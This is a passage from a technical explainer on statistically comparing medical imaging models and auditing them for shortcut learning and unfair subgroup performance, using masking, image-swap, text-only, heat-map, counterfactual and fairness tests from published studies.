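A single round of cross-validation gives the mean and variance of the differences, but there are three unknowns: the true difference, σ² and ρ. This is why Nadeau and Bengio had to assume a value for ρ. Zeng and colleagues' split-half repeated (SHARP) test changes the cross-validation so that the analyst can estimate all three:

1. Divide the patients at random into halves A and B.
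2. Compare the two models by cross-validation within A and average the differences over the folds. Do the same within B.
3. Repeat this with new random halves, for example 60 times.

The two averages from one split are independent because no patient contributes to both. Their squared gap is 2σ² on average, which gives the variance. Averages from different splits share patients and so lie closer together, with a mean squared gap of 2σ²(1 − ρ), which gives the correlation. With *J* splits, the variance of the overall mean is:

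σ² × (1/(2*J*) + ρ(*J* − 1)/*J*)

If σ is 0.02 and ρ is 0.4, the standard error is 0.0141 after one split and 0.0127 after 60. It never falls below 0.0126, so adding more splits cannot make a negligible difference between models statistically significant.

SHARP assumes that all pairs of averages from different splits have the same correlation and that the averages roughly follow a bell curve. It also assumes that patients are independent, so all records of one person must stay in the same half. Its main drawback is that every model trains on less than half of the data. A complex model that needs many patients may perform worse than a simple one in this test but better when both are trained on the full dataset. The test also takes more computing. With 60 splits and five folds, comparing two models requires 1,200 training runs before any tuning, compared with 20 for one round of tenfold cross-validation.

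In the simulations, SHARP kept false positives near or below 5% in nearly all scenarios. It detected real differences at least as often as the corrected t-test, and its 95% confidence intervals contained the true difference about 96% of the time. This evidence comes from the team that invented the test. An earlier test described by Nadeau and Bengio also used halves of the data, splitting it repeatedly to estimate the variance, but it estimated performance from the full data. For small datasets, Zeng and colleagues consider the corrected t-test a reasonable alternative.

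A team with many patients can avoid the problem by training each model once and comparing the two on a separate test set. An ordinary paired test is then valid because the test patients are independent and the models are fixed. But the result applies only to those two trained models, and another random split might favour the other model.

### What a report of a comparison should contain

Zeng and colleagues ask for the first three items below, and the others follow from the problems described above.

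- The number of folds and repetitions.
- The name of the test, whether it was one-sided or two-sided, and how the researchers calculated any confidence interval.
- The number of values that entered the test. Fivefold cross-validation with 100 repetitions can supply 500 differences or 100 averages, and the corrected t-test gives too many false positives if an analyst feeds it the averages.
- The scores of age and sex alone, of the existing risk score, and of the new measurements combined with them. If the paper claims that certain features are special, it also needs the scores of random sets.
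- The settings tried for each model, including the older ones.
- The size of the difference with its confidence interval, and the smallest difference that would matter to patients, chosen in advance. With enough patients, even a trivial difference becomes significant.
- The number of comparisons. Ten independent tests at the 5% level have a 40% chance of at least one false positive. Williams describes the Bonferroni correction, which divides the level by the number of tests, here to 0.5%.

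## Finding out what a trained model relies on

In a fair comparison, a model can outperform every competing model and predictions based on age and sex, yet still owe its score to a shortcut. To find out whether it does, an analyst has to change the model's input and measure how its output changes. The simplest way is to hide the visible signs of disease. If a model still recognises skin cancer when a black box covers the lesion, it is using something else in the image.

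### Hiding the diseased region

Bissoto, Fornaciali and colleagues (2019), in *(De)Constructing Bias on Skin Lesion Datasets*, ran this test on 2,594 close-up skin images from the ISIC Archive, a public collection. They blacked out the lesion, then covered its outline with a box, and finally enlarged the box to about 70% of the image. For each version, they trained a new network and tested it on images altered in the same way. The AUC fell only from 0.863 on intact images to 0.711 with the largest box, according to a follow-up by Bissoto, Valle and Avila (2020), *Debiasing Skin Lesion Datasets and Models?* A network given entirely black images scored 0.50, which is chance level.

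In a separate benchmark, 157 German dermatologists had reached an AUC of 0.67 on 100 intact images from the same archive. The comparison with the networks is loose, because the images differed and the dermatologists had not trained on the archive, but no dermatologist could diagnose a lesion covered by a box.

For the follow-up, the researchers labelled seven kinds of artefact by hand, including hair, rulers, ink marks and gel bubbles. None was strongly correlated with malignancy. The networks may combine many weak clues, but the researchers think it more likely that they detect differences between cameras that people cannot see. The surrounding skin may also contain legitimate information. For example, it can show a patient's age, and melanoma is more common in older people. Masking can therefore show that the area outside the lesion contains information about the diagnosis, but not what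 that information is.

These experiments also don't show what a network trained on intact images relies on. It may rely mostly on the lesion, whereas a network trained on images with the lesions removed has to use the rest of the image. To test a finished model, the analyst has to mask the test images without retraining the model.

Sourget, Hestbek-Møller and colleagues (2024), in *Mask of truth*, did both with 93,203 chest X-rays from PadChest, the Valencian collection that supplied negative images for one of the covid-19 datasets. A network trained on full images had an AUC of 0.86 for pleural effusion (fluid around the lungs) when the lungs were blacked out. With only the lungs, cut out along their outline, the AUC was 0.47, no better than guessing. The AUC rose to 0.91 when the cut-out was a rectangle that also included the area between and beside the lungs.

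Effusion is a difficult test case because the fluid collects between the lung and the chest wall and may lie outside the outline of the lungs. Pneumonia affects the lungs themselves, yet new networks trained on images without the lungs still recognised it with an AUC of at least 0.74, even when a rectangle hid the whole lung area. The 2025 journal version of *Mask of Truth* also predicted each disease from birth year, sex and the direction of the X-ray beam. These three facts gave an AUC of only 0.60 for pneumonia, so they do not fully explain the result. As the masks were enlarged step by step, the network trained on full images stayed above chance for pneumonia until none of the image was left.

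A radiology resident with five years of experience also read 75 X-rays, with and without masks. In the images without lungs, the resident found two of the 35 instances of disease, one of which was an enlarged heart that was still visible. This supports the view that the network used something other than the signs doctors look for, but does not prove it. A network might detect real signs that a person overlooks, and the resident also found some unmasked images hard to interpret without knowing how the X-ray had been taken.

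### What the mask itself gives away

A mask that follows the edge of a lesion hides its colour and texture but preserves its shape and size. Melanomas tend to be larger and more irregular than harmless moles, so a black silhouette can reveal the diagnosis. Bissoto, Valle and Avila measured how much the silhouette reveals by replacing everything around the lesion with the average of the training images, so that little more than the black shape should differ between the masked images.

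| Version of the ISIC images | AUC, real surroundings | AUC, surroundings replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Intact lesion | 0.863 | 0.815 |
| Lesion blacked out, outline visible | 0.773 | 0.727 |
| Box over the lesion and its outline | 0.771 | 0.670 |
| Box over about 70% of the image | 0.711 | 0.598 |

Even the largest box probably carried some information about the lesion, because lesions too big for the standard box got a bigger one and boxes near the edge of the image were cut off. If the box alone gives an AUC of 0.598, it could account for almost half of the bottom row's advantage over guessing. The rest has to come from the surroundings.

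Sourget and colleagues found a more deceptive case in 1,345 photographs of the back of the eye. Doctors diagnose glaucoma partly by comparing the optic disc, where the nerve leaves the eye, with the hollow at its centre. The size of the disc alone is not a sign of the disease. At first the networks seemed to use the disc appropriately, because the AUC fell from 0.68 on full images to 0.58 without the disc and 0.44 when a rectangle hid both the disc and its outline.

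The networks reached an AUC of 0.78 when given only the disc, cut out along its edge, and 0.64 when the cut-out was a rectangle. The researchers suspected that the size of the cut-out mattered. When they enlarged the masks in only one of the two classes, the AUC of the networks trained on the disc alone reached 1.0 at the smallest enlargement. These networks used the right part of the eye but responded strongly to the size of the cut-out, which should not decide the diagnosis.

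Four controls guard against such mistakes:

1. Use a mask of the same shape, size and position for every patient, large enough for the largest lesion.
2. Train a model on the masks alone, against a uniform background. An AUC above 0.5 measures what they give away.
3. Cover an equally large area elsewhere in the image. If this lowers the score just as much, the model is reacting to the damage and not to the loss of evidence.
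4. Cover the whole image. The AUC should then be 0.5.

### Removing the image from the question

Vision-language models take an image and a written question, such as "Is there fluid around the lungs?", and answer in words. The text gives them another source of shortcuts, because some questions are easy to answer from general medical knowledge and others may have been in the training data. Testers measure how much a model relies on these shortcuts by leaving out the whole image.

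Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, did this with four leading models of 2025 and six benchmarks, three of them medical. They asked the usual questions without mentioning that the images were missing, and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images × 100%

On average, the models kept 70 to 80% of their accuracy. The averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60 to 99%, and the medical benchmarks were towards the upper end.

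The mirage score does not account for guessing. On yes-or-no questions, a model that is right 75% of the time with images and 50% without them scores 67%, even though it could get 50% by guessing alone. Subtracting the guessing rate from both accuracies corrects for this. On MedXpertQA-MM, a set of medical questions with five options each, GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. Subtracting the 20% expected from guessing lowers the score to just over 52%, which is still high for questions meant to test image reading.

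Some of the paper's counts also suggest less reliance on text. Gemini-3-Pro answered 758 of the 2,000 MedXpertQA-MM questions without images, for a score of 49%, and it scored 47% on a microscopy benchmark. In both cases, the images added more than the text alone did, contrary to the paper's statement that this never happened.

The most extreme result comes from ReXVQA, a benchmark of about 696,000 multiple-choice questions on chest X-rays. Asadi and colleagues trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 of the questions and answers. On unpublished test questions, it beat all the leading vision-language models and scored more than 10% higher than radiologists on average. Its explanations were sometimes indistinguishable from those written by people who had the X-ray. The model had learned regularities in how the benchmark's questions and answers were written, which the radiologists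 had no chance to study. Its score is evidence against the benchmark's validity and does not measure the model's ability to diagnose patients.

Some benchmark developers already look for such questions by telling a model that the image is missing and asking it to guess. This check may miss some of them. When Asadi and colleagues gave GPT-5.1 that instruction, its accuracy was lower in most categories than when they removed the image without telling it. They suspect that the model reasons differently when it assumes an image is present, but they did not identify the mechanism.

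The team also asked the models 200 questions about images that did not exist, and on average the models confidently described the missing images more than 60% of the time. When asked to diagnose non-existent scans and skin photographs, Gemini-3-Pro named diseases more often than it reported a normal result or declined. If an upload fails, a user could receive a melanoma diagnosis from a model that never received the image.

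### Cleaning a benchmark

Asadi and colleagues propose a procedure called B-Clean for comparing models on existing benchmarks:

1. Ask every model all the questions without images, and without saying that they are missing.
2. Delete each question that at least one model answered correctly.
3. If desired, train a text-only model on the benchmark's training questions and the deleted ones, and delete whatever it can answer too.
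4. Score all the models, with images, on the questions that remain.

They skipped the optional third step and still deleted about three quarters of the questions in each of three benchmarks. On the microscopy benchmark, GPT-5.1's accuracy fell from 61.5% to 15.4%. The models' ranking changed on two of the three benchmarks.

The models answered many of the deleted questions correctly by chance. If three models guess independently on questions with five options, at least one will be right on 1 − 0.8³, or 49%, of the questions. Deleting those questions would remove about half of even a flawless benchmark.

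The remaining questions are also unusually hard, because every model answered them wrongly from the text alone. A model that sometimes falls back on its text-only answer can score below the 20% expected from guessing, as GPT-5.1 did with 15.4%. The cleaned score therefore understates how well a model reads images. Asadi and colleagues recommend it only for comparing the models that took part in the cleaning.

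### A flawed benchmark or a model that ignores images

A high score without images proves that the questions can be answered from the text, but the model may still use the image when it has one. To find out whether it does, the tester has to keep the question the same and change the image.

In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested eight systems that anyone can download on 2,548 yes-or-no questions. For questions about whether a finding was present, they replaced the X-ray with two from other patients, one for which the correct answer was the same and one for which it was the opposite. A model that recognises the finding should keep its answer in the first case and change it in the second. The last two columns count only answers that were correct with the original X-ray.

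| System | Accuracy, all questions | Changed answers, same finding | Changed answers, opposite finding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-26B | 69% | 22% | 54% |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 65% | 26% | 48% |
| MedGemma-1.5-4B | 58% | 24% | 54% |
| MedGemma-27B, without images | 55% | 0% | 0% |
| LLaVA-Med-7B | 48% | 0% | 0% |
| Mistral-Small-4-119B | 47% | 14% | 15% |

LLaVA-Med answered "yes" to every question, whatever the image. Mistral changed its answers about equally often whether or not the finding had changed. The top three models use the X-ray, but when the correct answer was reversed, they left about half of their previously correct answers unchanged. The models fell into the same groups on 1,380 questions about X-rays from another hospital.

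This would not have been visible from accuracy alone. On the 452 questions where the finding was always present, MedGemma-27B scored 92% without receiving any image, because it answers "yes" to nearly everything. On a set of 80 such cases, LLaVA-Med scored 100% and beat all three radiologists. On 200 cases where half the correct answers were "no", two of the radiologists scored 86% and 82%, while the systems scored between 50% and 73%.

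The audit also shows why removing the image can mislead. When Lotfinia and colleagues replaced the image with random noise or a photograph of a cat, every answer the top three models gave to a question about a finding was "no". Their accuracy therefore equalled the share of answered questions for which "no" was correct. They would have seemed to rely on the image if many patients in the benchmark were sick, but not if many were healthy.

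Answers that follow the swapped image show that the model uses the image, but not that it relies on signs of the disease. The replacement X-rays were selected only by the finding in question, so they could also have differed in other ways, such as a tube or another disease. The team also blacked out the area that a radiologist had marked as evidence. This changed 18 to 34% of the top three models' correct answers. A mask of the same size, usually placed at the mirror-image position, changed 10 to 15%.

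A model may have a low figure here without relying on a shortcut. When two radiologists read masked X-rays, one changed 38% of the correct answers and the other 13%. Many findings extend beyond the marked area, and when two radiologists reviewed 120 of the markings, one judged that 58 covered the main location and the other judged that 47 did. The models' stated confidence did not help identify well-founded answers, because it was lower, on average, for the correct answers that depended on the marked area.

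In tests, other models also relied on images, but less than their scores suggest. *OpenMedReason* (2026) reports that blank images lowered the accuracy of five models by roughly 25% on its own benchmark, and lowered a score for their written reasoning by 30 to 51%. *MedProb* (2026) trained simple classifiers to predict the answer from the internal activity of Llama-3.2-11B-Vision. On the SLAKE benchmark, the classifiers were right 82.4% of the time with the correct image, 67.2% with a blank image and 66.5% with another patient's image. The correct image helped less on VQA-RAD, a set of radiology questions, where the figures were 76.0%, 68.4% and 65.8%.

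*Mirage* covers commercial models from 2025, and Lotfinia and colleagues tested only downloadable ones, so neither study establishes how the strongest models of late 2026 behave. The swaps require only a model's answers, so anyone with access to a commercial model can run them.

### Heat maps

A heat map colours each part of an image by its estimated contribution to the model's output. Many papers include a heat map with the diseased area in red as evidence that the model has learned the disease.

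SHAP, the method that Sourget and colleagues used, divides the image into patches, hides different combinations of them and measures how the output changes. Suppose an X-ray has only two patches, one with a lung and one with a side marker. The model predicts a risk of 10% if both are hidden, 30% if only the lung is visible, 60% if only the marker is visible and 90% if both are visible. Revealing the marker raises the predicted risk by 50 percentage points when the lung is hidden and by 60 when the lung is visible, so the marker's contribution is the average, 55 points. The lung's contribution is the average of 20 and 30, or 25 points. Together, the two contributions add up to the rise from 10% to 90%. Real images have too many patches to try every combination, so the program tries only a sample of the combinations.

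Heat maps can expose a shortcut that sits in a specific part of the image. For an enlarged heart, the maps of Sourget and colleagues highlighted the heart but also a pacemaker, which does not cause the condition. The maps were less helpful when the lungs were hidden, because they highlighted patches at the edge of the image for no apparent reason. Each map also describes a single image, so it may miss something like scanner noise that is spread over every image.

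A more basic limitation is that a heat map shows where a model finds its information but not which property of that place it uses. In the eye photographs, the maps highlighted the optic disc, where a doctor would look, but the masking experiment suggested that the networks were using its size. A map that highlights the expected place is therefore weak evidence that the model uses the right property.

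A relevance map can also make a model appear to rely on the background when it does not. In *Beyond Classification*, Bai, Xu and colleagues (2026) examined a vision transformer, which splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them. It classified breast ultrasound images reliably, but the patches with the highest relevance often lay outside the tumour, which the paper interprets as reliance on the background. However, the map measures how similar each patch's internal representation is to the network's summary of the whole image. A background patch may have received information from the tumour during processing, so a high value there does not prove that the background influenced the diagnosis.

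Methods also differ in reliability. Sourget and colleagues chose SHAP because, in an earlier comparison, it revealed shortcuts in medical images better than methods such as Grad-CAM, which estimate how small changes inside the network would affect its output. An analyst can test a map from any method by hiding the patches it highlights and then, separately, the same number of other patches. If the output changes equally in both cases, the map does not show what the model relies on.

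### Changing one feature at a time

Masking removes everything in an area and leaves a black patch that no real X-ray contains. A counterfactual is an edited image that differs from the original in only one feature. DeGrave and colleagues made counterfactuals by hand by moving side markers between covid-19 X-rays. If an edit with no medical meaning changes the predicted risk, the model relies on the edited feature.

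Changes to anatomy are harder to draw by hand, so researchers increasingly use image generators. Sourget and colleagues mention RadEdit, which lets the user specify one area to change and another to leave alone. *RoentMod* presents a generator that modifies chest X-rays to find and correct shortcuts in other models. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest that edited X-rays would improve on their own swaps, because two versions of one patient's image could differ in a single finding.

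The risk is that the generator has learned the same spurious correlations as the model under test. If most of its training images of a collapsed lung also contained a chest drain, it may add a drain whenever someone asks for a collapsed lung. A change in the model's output would then say little about the lung. A careful test therefore includes these steps:

1. Edit the feature in both directions, for instance by adding a pacemaker to some X-rays and removing it from others.
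2. Subtract the original from the edited image to find unintended changes, and ask a radiologist whether the result looks real.
3. Run the generator on the same images without requesting any change. The output of the model under test should stay the same.
4. Repeat this for many patients and report the average change in predicted risk and how many diagnoses it reversed.

The last step is needed because single edited images, like those from the covid-19 study, do not show how often a feature determines the model's diagnosis. Like the metadata test, this method can only find shortcuts that somebody has thought of.

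### Beer, beans and knee X-rays

Hill, Koback and Schilling (2024) trained networks to predict from knee X-rays whether patients avoided beer or refried beans, a task that makes no medical sense. They used more than 25,000 X-rays from the Osteoarthritis Initiative, a large US study of knee disease. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism?* reports that the networks achieved moderate accuracy and that the accompanying heat maps were spurious. The researchers ruled out chance as the explanation, but wrote that the models are "not uncovering a hidden truth about beans or beer", as quoted in Popular Science's *AI thought knee X-rays could tell if you drink beer*.

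A network could predict whether a patient avoids beer even if beer leaves no trace in the bone. Suppose it can tell from a knee X-ray whether the patient is a woman, and 60% of those who avoid beer are women, compared with 40% of those who drink it. By the formula for a yes-or-no fact, sex alone then gives an AUC of (1 + 0.6 − 0.4) / 2, or 0.60. The clinic, the patient's age and the year could each raise the AUC slightly. Hill told Healthcare in Europe that the algorithm could even learn the year in which an X-ray was taken.

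Such a model would pass most of the earlier checks. The patients are real, the developers can separate training from test data perfectly, and the model would score higher than models trained on shuffled labels because the association exists. It might even predict well for new patients from another city, if women there also drink less beer. The error is concluding that the knee contains information about drinking, which people notice because the claim is absurd. If the same network had predicted future heart disease with the same accuracy, a reader might have accepted the result as a discovery.

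Developers can check any surprising result by training the same type of model on the same images to predict something the images should not contain, such as a food preference. If that model succeeds, the images reveal differences between patients that could also have produced the medical result. The developers then need to show that the medical prediction still works when those differences are removed, for instance by matching patients on sex, age and clinic.

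### What each result means

In this table, a positive result is one that points to a problem.

| Test | Positive result | Negative result |
|---|---|---|
| Hide the diseased region from the finished model | The score survives: the model can answer from something else, unless the mask gives the disease away. | The score collapses: the model needs that region, or the mask confuses it. |
| Train a new model with the region hidden | It beats guessing: the images contain other clues, which the original model may or may not use. | It only guesses: this type of model finds no clue elsewhere, but there may be a shortcut inside the region. |
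| Train a model on the masks alone | It beats guessing: the masks reveal part of the answer. | It only guesses: the masks probably did not inflate the score. |
| Ask the questions without images | Accuracy is well above guessing: the benchmark can be answered from text. | Accuracy is near guessing: the questions need an image, but the model may use the wrong part of it. |
| Swap in an image with the opposite finding | Answers stay the same: the model does not use the finding in those cases. | Answers change, and do so much less after a swap with the same finding: the model uses the image, possibly through a shortcut. |
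| Draw a heat map | It highlights an irrelevant area: mask or edit that area to see whether it matters. | It highlights the diseased area: the model may still use the wrong feature there. |
| Edit one medically irrelevant feature | The output changes: the model depends on that feature or on a side effect of the edit. | The output stays the same: the model does not depend on that feature in these images, but it may depend on others. |
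| Predict an implausible trait | It works: the images reveal differences between patients that could also explain the medical result. | It fails: this trait leaves no usable trace, but other confounders may. |

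## Testing performance in subgroups of patients

A model that relies on a shortcut tends to fail in patients who lack it, but its average score can still look good if those patients are a minority. Suppose a test set contains X-rays of 1,000 patients with a collapsed lung, 800 of whom already have a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape.

| | Patients | Found | Missed | Sensitivity |
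|---|---|---|---|---|
| With drain | 800 | 760 | 40 | 95% |
| Without drain | 200 | 100 | 100 | 50% |
| All | 1,000 | 860 | 140 | 86% |

The overall sensitivity is 86%, but the model misses half of the untreated patients, who need the diagnosis most. Sensitivity also depends on the mix of treated and untreated patients. In an emergency department where 90% of collapsed lungs are untreated, the same model would detect only 54.5% of them overall (0.9 × 50% + 0.1 × 95%).

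### Chest drains in real X-rays

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports this pattern in ChestX-ray14, the collection from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). "Hidden stratification" means that a class such as "collapsed lung" contains unlabelled subgroups. A radiologist reviewed an existing network's errors and noticed that many of the collapsed lungs it had missed had no drain. The radiologist then labelled the drains in the test set and found that 80% of the collapsed lungs had one.

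Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with networks trained on CheXpert, a collection of X-rays from Stanford. Two data science students labelled the drains. Each test set had 300 X-rays of collapsed lungs and 300 other X-rays. In the mixed set, half of the collapsed lungs had a drain.

| Study | Test images | AUC, mixed | AUC, with drain | AUC, without drain |
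|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oakden-Rayner and colleagues | NIH | 0.87 | 0.94 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | CheXpert | 0.81 | 0.85 | 0.77 |
| Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues | NIH | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

If all three scores use the same negative images, the mixed AUC is the average of the other two, weighted by group size. The second study's scores fit this rule. In the first study, the weighted average is 0.91 but the mixed AUC is 0.87, so the scores probably come from slightly different sets of images. In the second study, increasing the training data from 4,000 to 24,000 images raised all the scores but narrowed the gap on CheXpert only from 10 to 8 points.

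A lower score without drains does not prove that the networks recognise drains, because treated patients may differ in other ways. None of the negative images in the second study contained a drain, so drains were a more reliable clue to pneumothorax than in a hospital, where doctors also use them to remove fluid. Adding and removing drains in the same images, as described in the previous section, would be a more direct test. Networks can still recognise untreated cases. *Deep Learning-based Diagnosis and Localization of Pneumothorax on Portable Supine Chest X-ray* reports AUCs above 0.94 for two systems after excluding all images with drains, though in a different set of patients.

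Some subgroups are harder to diagnose than others. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also examined a network that detected 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of the subtle ones. A performance gap between subgroups shows which patients a model diagnoses less accurately, but researchers need further tests to find out why.

### What an image reveals about the patient

A model can use age, sex or race as a shortcut if it can infer that attribute from the image and the attribute is linked to the label in the training data. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays*, trained networks to predict such attributes. In 1,296 patients with respiratory failure, the AUC was 0.96 for sex, 0.91 for obesity and 0.72 for being 63 or older. In two much larger collections, the AUC was at least 0.90 for age and close to 1 for sex.

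They then trained networks to detect heart failure on data in which sex matched the diagnosis perfectly. On test patients whose sex and diagnosis were not linked, the AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.81 for a network trained on data without the link. Networks can therefore use sex as a shortcut, although such an extreme link is unlikely in real data.

Race in these datasets is a social category, reported by patients or recorded by staff. In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) predicted it from chest X-rays with AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 at hospitals that had not supplied the training data. Radiologists are not known to be able to do this. The researchers could not identify what made the prediction possible. A model that combined age, sex, disease and body build reached an AUC of only about 0.65, and the network usually did almost as well with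 one ninth of the image as with the whole image.

Jabbour and colleagues obtained an AUC of only 0.66 when predicting race. Gichoya and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from how that network was pretrained on other datasets. Sample size is another likely reason, because only 9% of the 1,296 patients were Black, which left roughly 75 for training.

The result also depends on the type of image. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, Duffy, Clarke and colleagues (2022) predicted race from ultrasound videos of the heart, with AUCs of 0.63 to 0.71 at a second hospital. When they changed how strongly race was linked to age or sex in the training data, the AUC ranged from 0.53 to 0.85. At the upper end, the network was probably detecting age or sex and using it to predict race.

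### Why detecting an attribute does not prove its use

Researchers often test whether a diagnostic network contains information about race by freezing it and training a new final layer to predict race from its internal representation. Glocker, Jones and colleagues (2023) argue in *Algorithmic encoding of protected characteristics in chest X-ray disease detection models* that a positive result is necessary but not sufficient to show that the diagnosis depends on race.

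Suppose a network reduces each X-ray to two numbers, *a* and *b*, and diagnoses disease from *a* + *b*. Suppose also that *a* − *b* is enough to determine the patient's sex. A new final layer could then learn to subtract the numbers and predict sex perfectly. But if the sums have the same distribution in men and women, the diagnosis does not depend on sex.

Networks also encode such attributes without having learned to diagnose anything. *Demographic Encoding is Not Exposure* (2026) predicted sex with an AUC of 0.98 and race with an AUC of 0.76 from the chest X-ray representations of DINOv2, a network trained on general images. According to the literature review in *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness* (2026), diagnostic networks encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on ordinary photographs, so learning to diagnose disease had apparently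 added little racial information.

### The shortcut test

To find out whether the information matters, one has to change how much of it the model encodes and see whether its errors change too. Brown, Tomasev and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, did this for age and pleural effusion:

1. Train a network to detect effusion, freeze it, and train a simple predictor to estimate age from its representation. The average error measures how well the network encodes age. Here it was 11.9 years.
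2. Find the limits of this measure. A network trained only to estimate age was wrong by 6.4 years on average, and giving everyone the mean age was wrong by 13.6 years.
3. Retrain the effusion network with a second output that predicts age. Depending on a setting, training either strengthens the age information in the shared representation or removes it. Brown and colleagues tried 25 settings with five random seeds each, which gave 125 networks.
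4. Measure how unfair each network is. The measure, called separation, is based on how the odds of a positive result change with age, first among patients with effusion and then among those without. It is the average size of the two slopes. At 0 there is no trend, and at 0.01 the odds change by about 10.5% per decade, because e^(0.01 × 10) = 1.105.
5. Discard networks with an AUC below 0.8, and correlate the age error with separation among the rest. If networks that encode age less well are also fairer, the correlation is negative, which suggests a shortcut.

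The researchers also made the age difference between sick and healthy training patients larger or smaller by leaving some patients out. The last row of the table comes from a separate model for skin conditions.

| Training data | Difference in mean age between classes | Correlation | *p*-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effusion, original | 3.1 years | −0.22 | 0.016 |
| Effusion, strengthened link | 11.2 years | −0.67 | below 0.001 |
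| Effusion, balanced | about 0 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Acne | 18.6 years | −0.18 | 0.07 |

The test gave the expected results when the researchers strengthened or removed the link. It also confirmed that the amount of age information a network encodes poorly predicts its disparity on its own. Among networks that could estimate age to within 8.5 to 9.5 years, the disparity was 1.6% per decade for those trained on balanced data and 47% per decade for those trained on data with the strengthened link.

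Brown and colleagues conclude that a shortcut is not the main reason the acne model works less well in older people. This conclusion is less certain than it sounds, because the correlation for acne is almost as strong as the one for the original effusion data, which they count as evidence of a shortcut. The main difference is that only the effusion correlation is statistically significant at the 5% level.

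For this test, Brown and colleagues define shortcuts to include more than spurious correlations, because age is a real risk factor for many diseases. They count reliance on an attribute as a shortcut if it makes the model less fair without considerably improving its performance. In a further experiment on enlarged hearts, networks that encoded race more strongly tended to be less fair (a correlation of 0.47), and some of the fairer networks performed as well as the original.

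The method retrains the network many times, so it tests a way of training rather than one finished model. It can also mislead if the setting does not change the encoding, or if the subgroups are too small to measure fairness. *Shortcut or Overlap?* (2026) audits finished networks without retraining them and controls for age by matching patients.

### Why fairness at one hospital may not carry over

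Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) looked for demographic shortcuts on a larger scale in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*. They trained 3,456 networks on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital to recognise an enlarged heart, effusion, a collapsed lung or the absence of any finding. For each network, they measured the gap between two groups in the share of sick patients it missed.

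The networks had performance gaps by age, sex, race, and sex and race combined. The largest gap, between age groups, reached 30 percentage points. Networks that encoded an attribute more strongly tended to have larger gaps. The correlation was 0.82 for age when the task was to recognise images without findings, 0.71 for race and effusion, and 0.59 for sex and collapsed lungs. Yang and colleagues conclude that the networks use these attributes as shortcuts. The correlations alone do not prove this, because a training setting could affect both the encoding and the gap.

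The gap between subgroups varies with the type of image. An earlier version of the study, *The Limits of Fair Medical Imaging AI In The Wild* (2023), reports a gap of 43 points between age groups for diabetic and other retinal damage, but gaps below 2 points for skin images.

At the original hospital, an ordinary network for detecting enlarged hearts had a gap of 20 points between patients aged 18 to 40 and those over 80. Training methods that give more weight to neglected groups or remove demographic information closed this gap at that hospital, with a similar AUC. However, in the task of recognising images without findings, networks with smaller gaps in missed disease had larger differences in calibration between groups.

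Yang and colleagues then tested the networks on five collections from elsewhere. Networks with a high AUC in Boston usually had a high AUC in the other collections too, but fairness was less predictable. In 5 of 16 combinations of task and attribute, the networks that were fairer in Boston tended to be less fair elsewhere, and in 3 more, fairness in Boston was only weakly related to fairness elsewhere.

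Moving a model to another hospital does not affect all patients equally. The gap in error rates between two groups at the new hospital equals the original gap plus the change in the first group's error rate minus the change in the second's. A network trained at Stanford to recognise images without findings had almost no gap between men and women there. In Boston, the share of sick patients it classified as healthy rose by 3.9 percentage points among women and 0.8 among men, which produced a gap of 3.2 points. A correction based only on Stanford patients could not have accounted for that difference.

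If developers have no data from the new hospital, Yang and colleagues advise choosing the network that encodes the least demographic information among those that perform well. Across 42 combinations of collection, task and attribute, this led to smaller gaps between patient groups in outside data than choosing the network with the smallest gap in the development data. It doesn't guarantee small gaps at a new hospital, so each hospital still has to measure the error rates of its own patient groups.

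### Ranking errors and cut-off errors

Error rates can differ between groups even when a model recognises disease equally well in each. If the model raises every score in one group by the same small amount, that group's AUC stays the same, but more of its patients exceed the common cut-off, so both false alarms and detected cases increase.

In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) found that networks more often classified sick patients as healthy if the patients belonged to under-served groups. Glocker and colleagues saw the same pattern in the Boston data. Among patients with a finding, a network classified 25% of Black patients and 19% of White patients as healthy, although the AUC was 0.85 in both groups.

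They then resampled the test set so that the groups had similar ages and rates of disease. The figures became 21% and 20%, so most of the gap came from differences between the groups of patients tested. For effusion, the gap stayed at five percentage points. The network found 79% of cases in Black patients and 84% in White patients before resampling, and 80% and 85% afterwards.

*Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) checked 117 chest X-ray models at the Boston and Stanford hospitals. Within each hospital, no model had a statistically significant racial difference in AUC. But at the common cut-off, false alarm rates differed significantly by race for 107 models in Boston and 54 at Stanford. Across all models, the median gap in Boston was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays without the finding, and at Stanford it was 6.

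Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining a model. They also warn that a non-significant difference between groups is not evidence that the model performs equally well in them. In Boston, the test could typically detect a difference in AUC only if it was about 0.08 or larger.

### Choosing subgroups and finding unlabelled ones

Researchers should name the subgroups before they see the results, because every extra comparison adds a chance of a false positive. The subgroups should cover age, sex and recorded race, as well as the type of scanner, the severity of the disease and signs of earlier treatment. A clinician can identify the patients in whom a missed diagnosis would do the most harm.

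Hospital records may not contain the deciding feature, though. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that clinically important failures do not always follow the recorded attributes. One remedy is to have a specialist look through the errors, which is how the chest drains came to light. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tried to automate the search:

1. Take the network's internal representations of all test patients with the disease.
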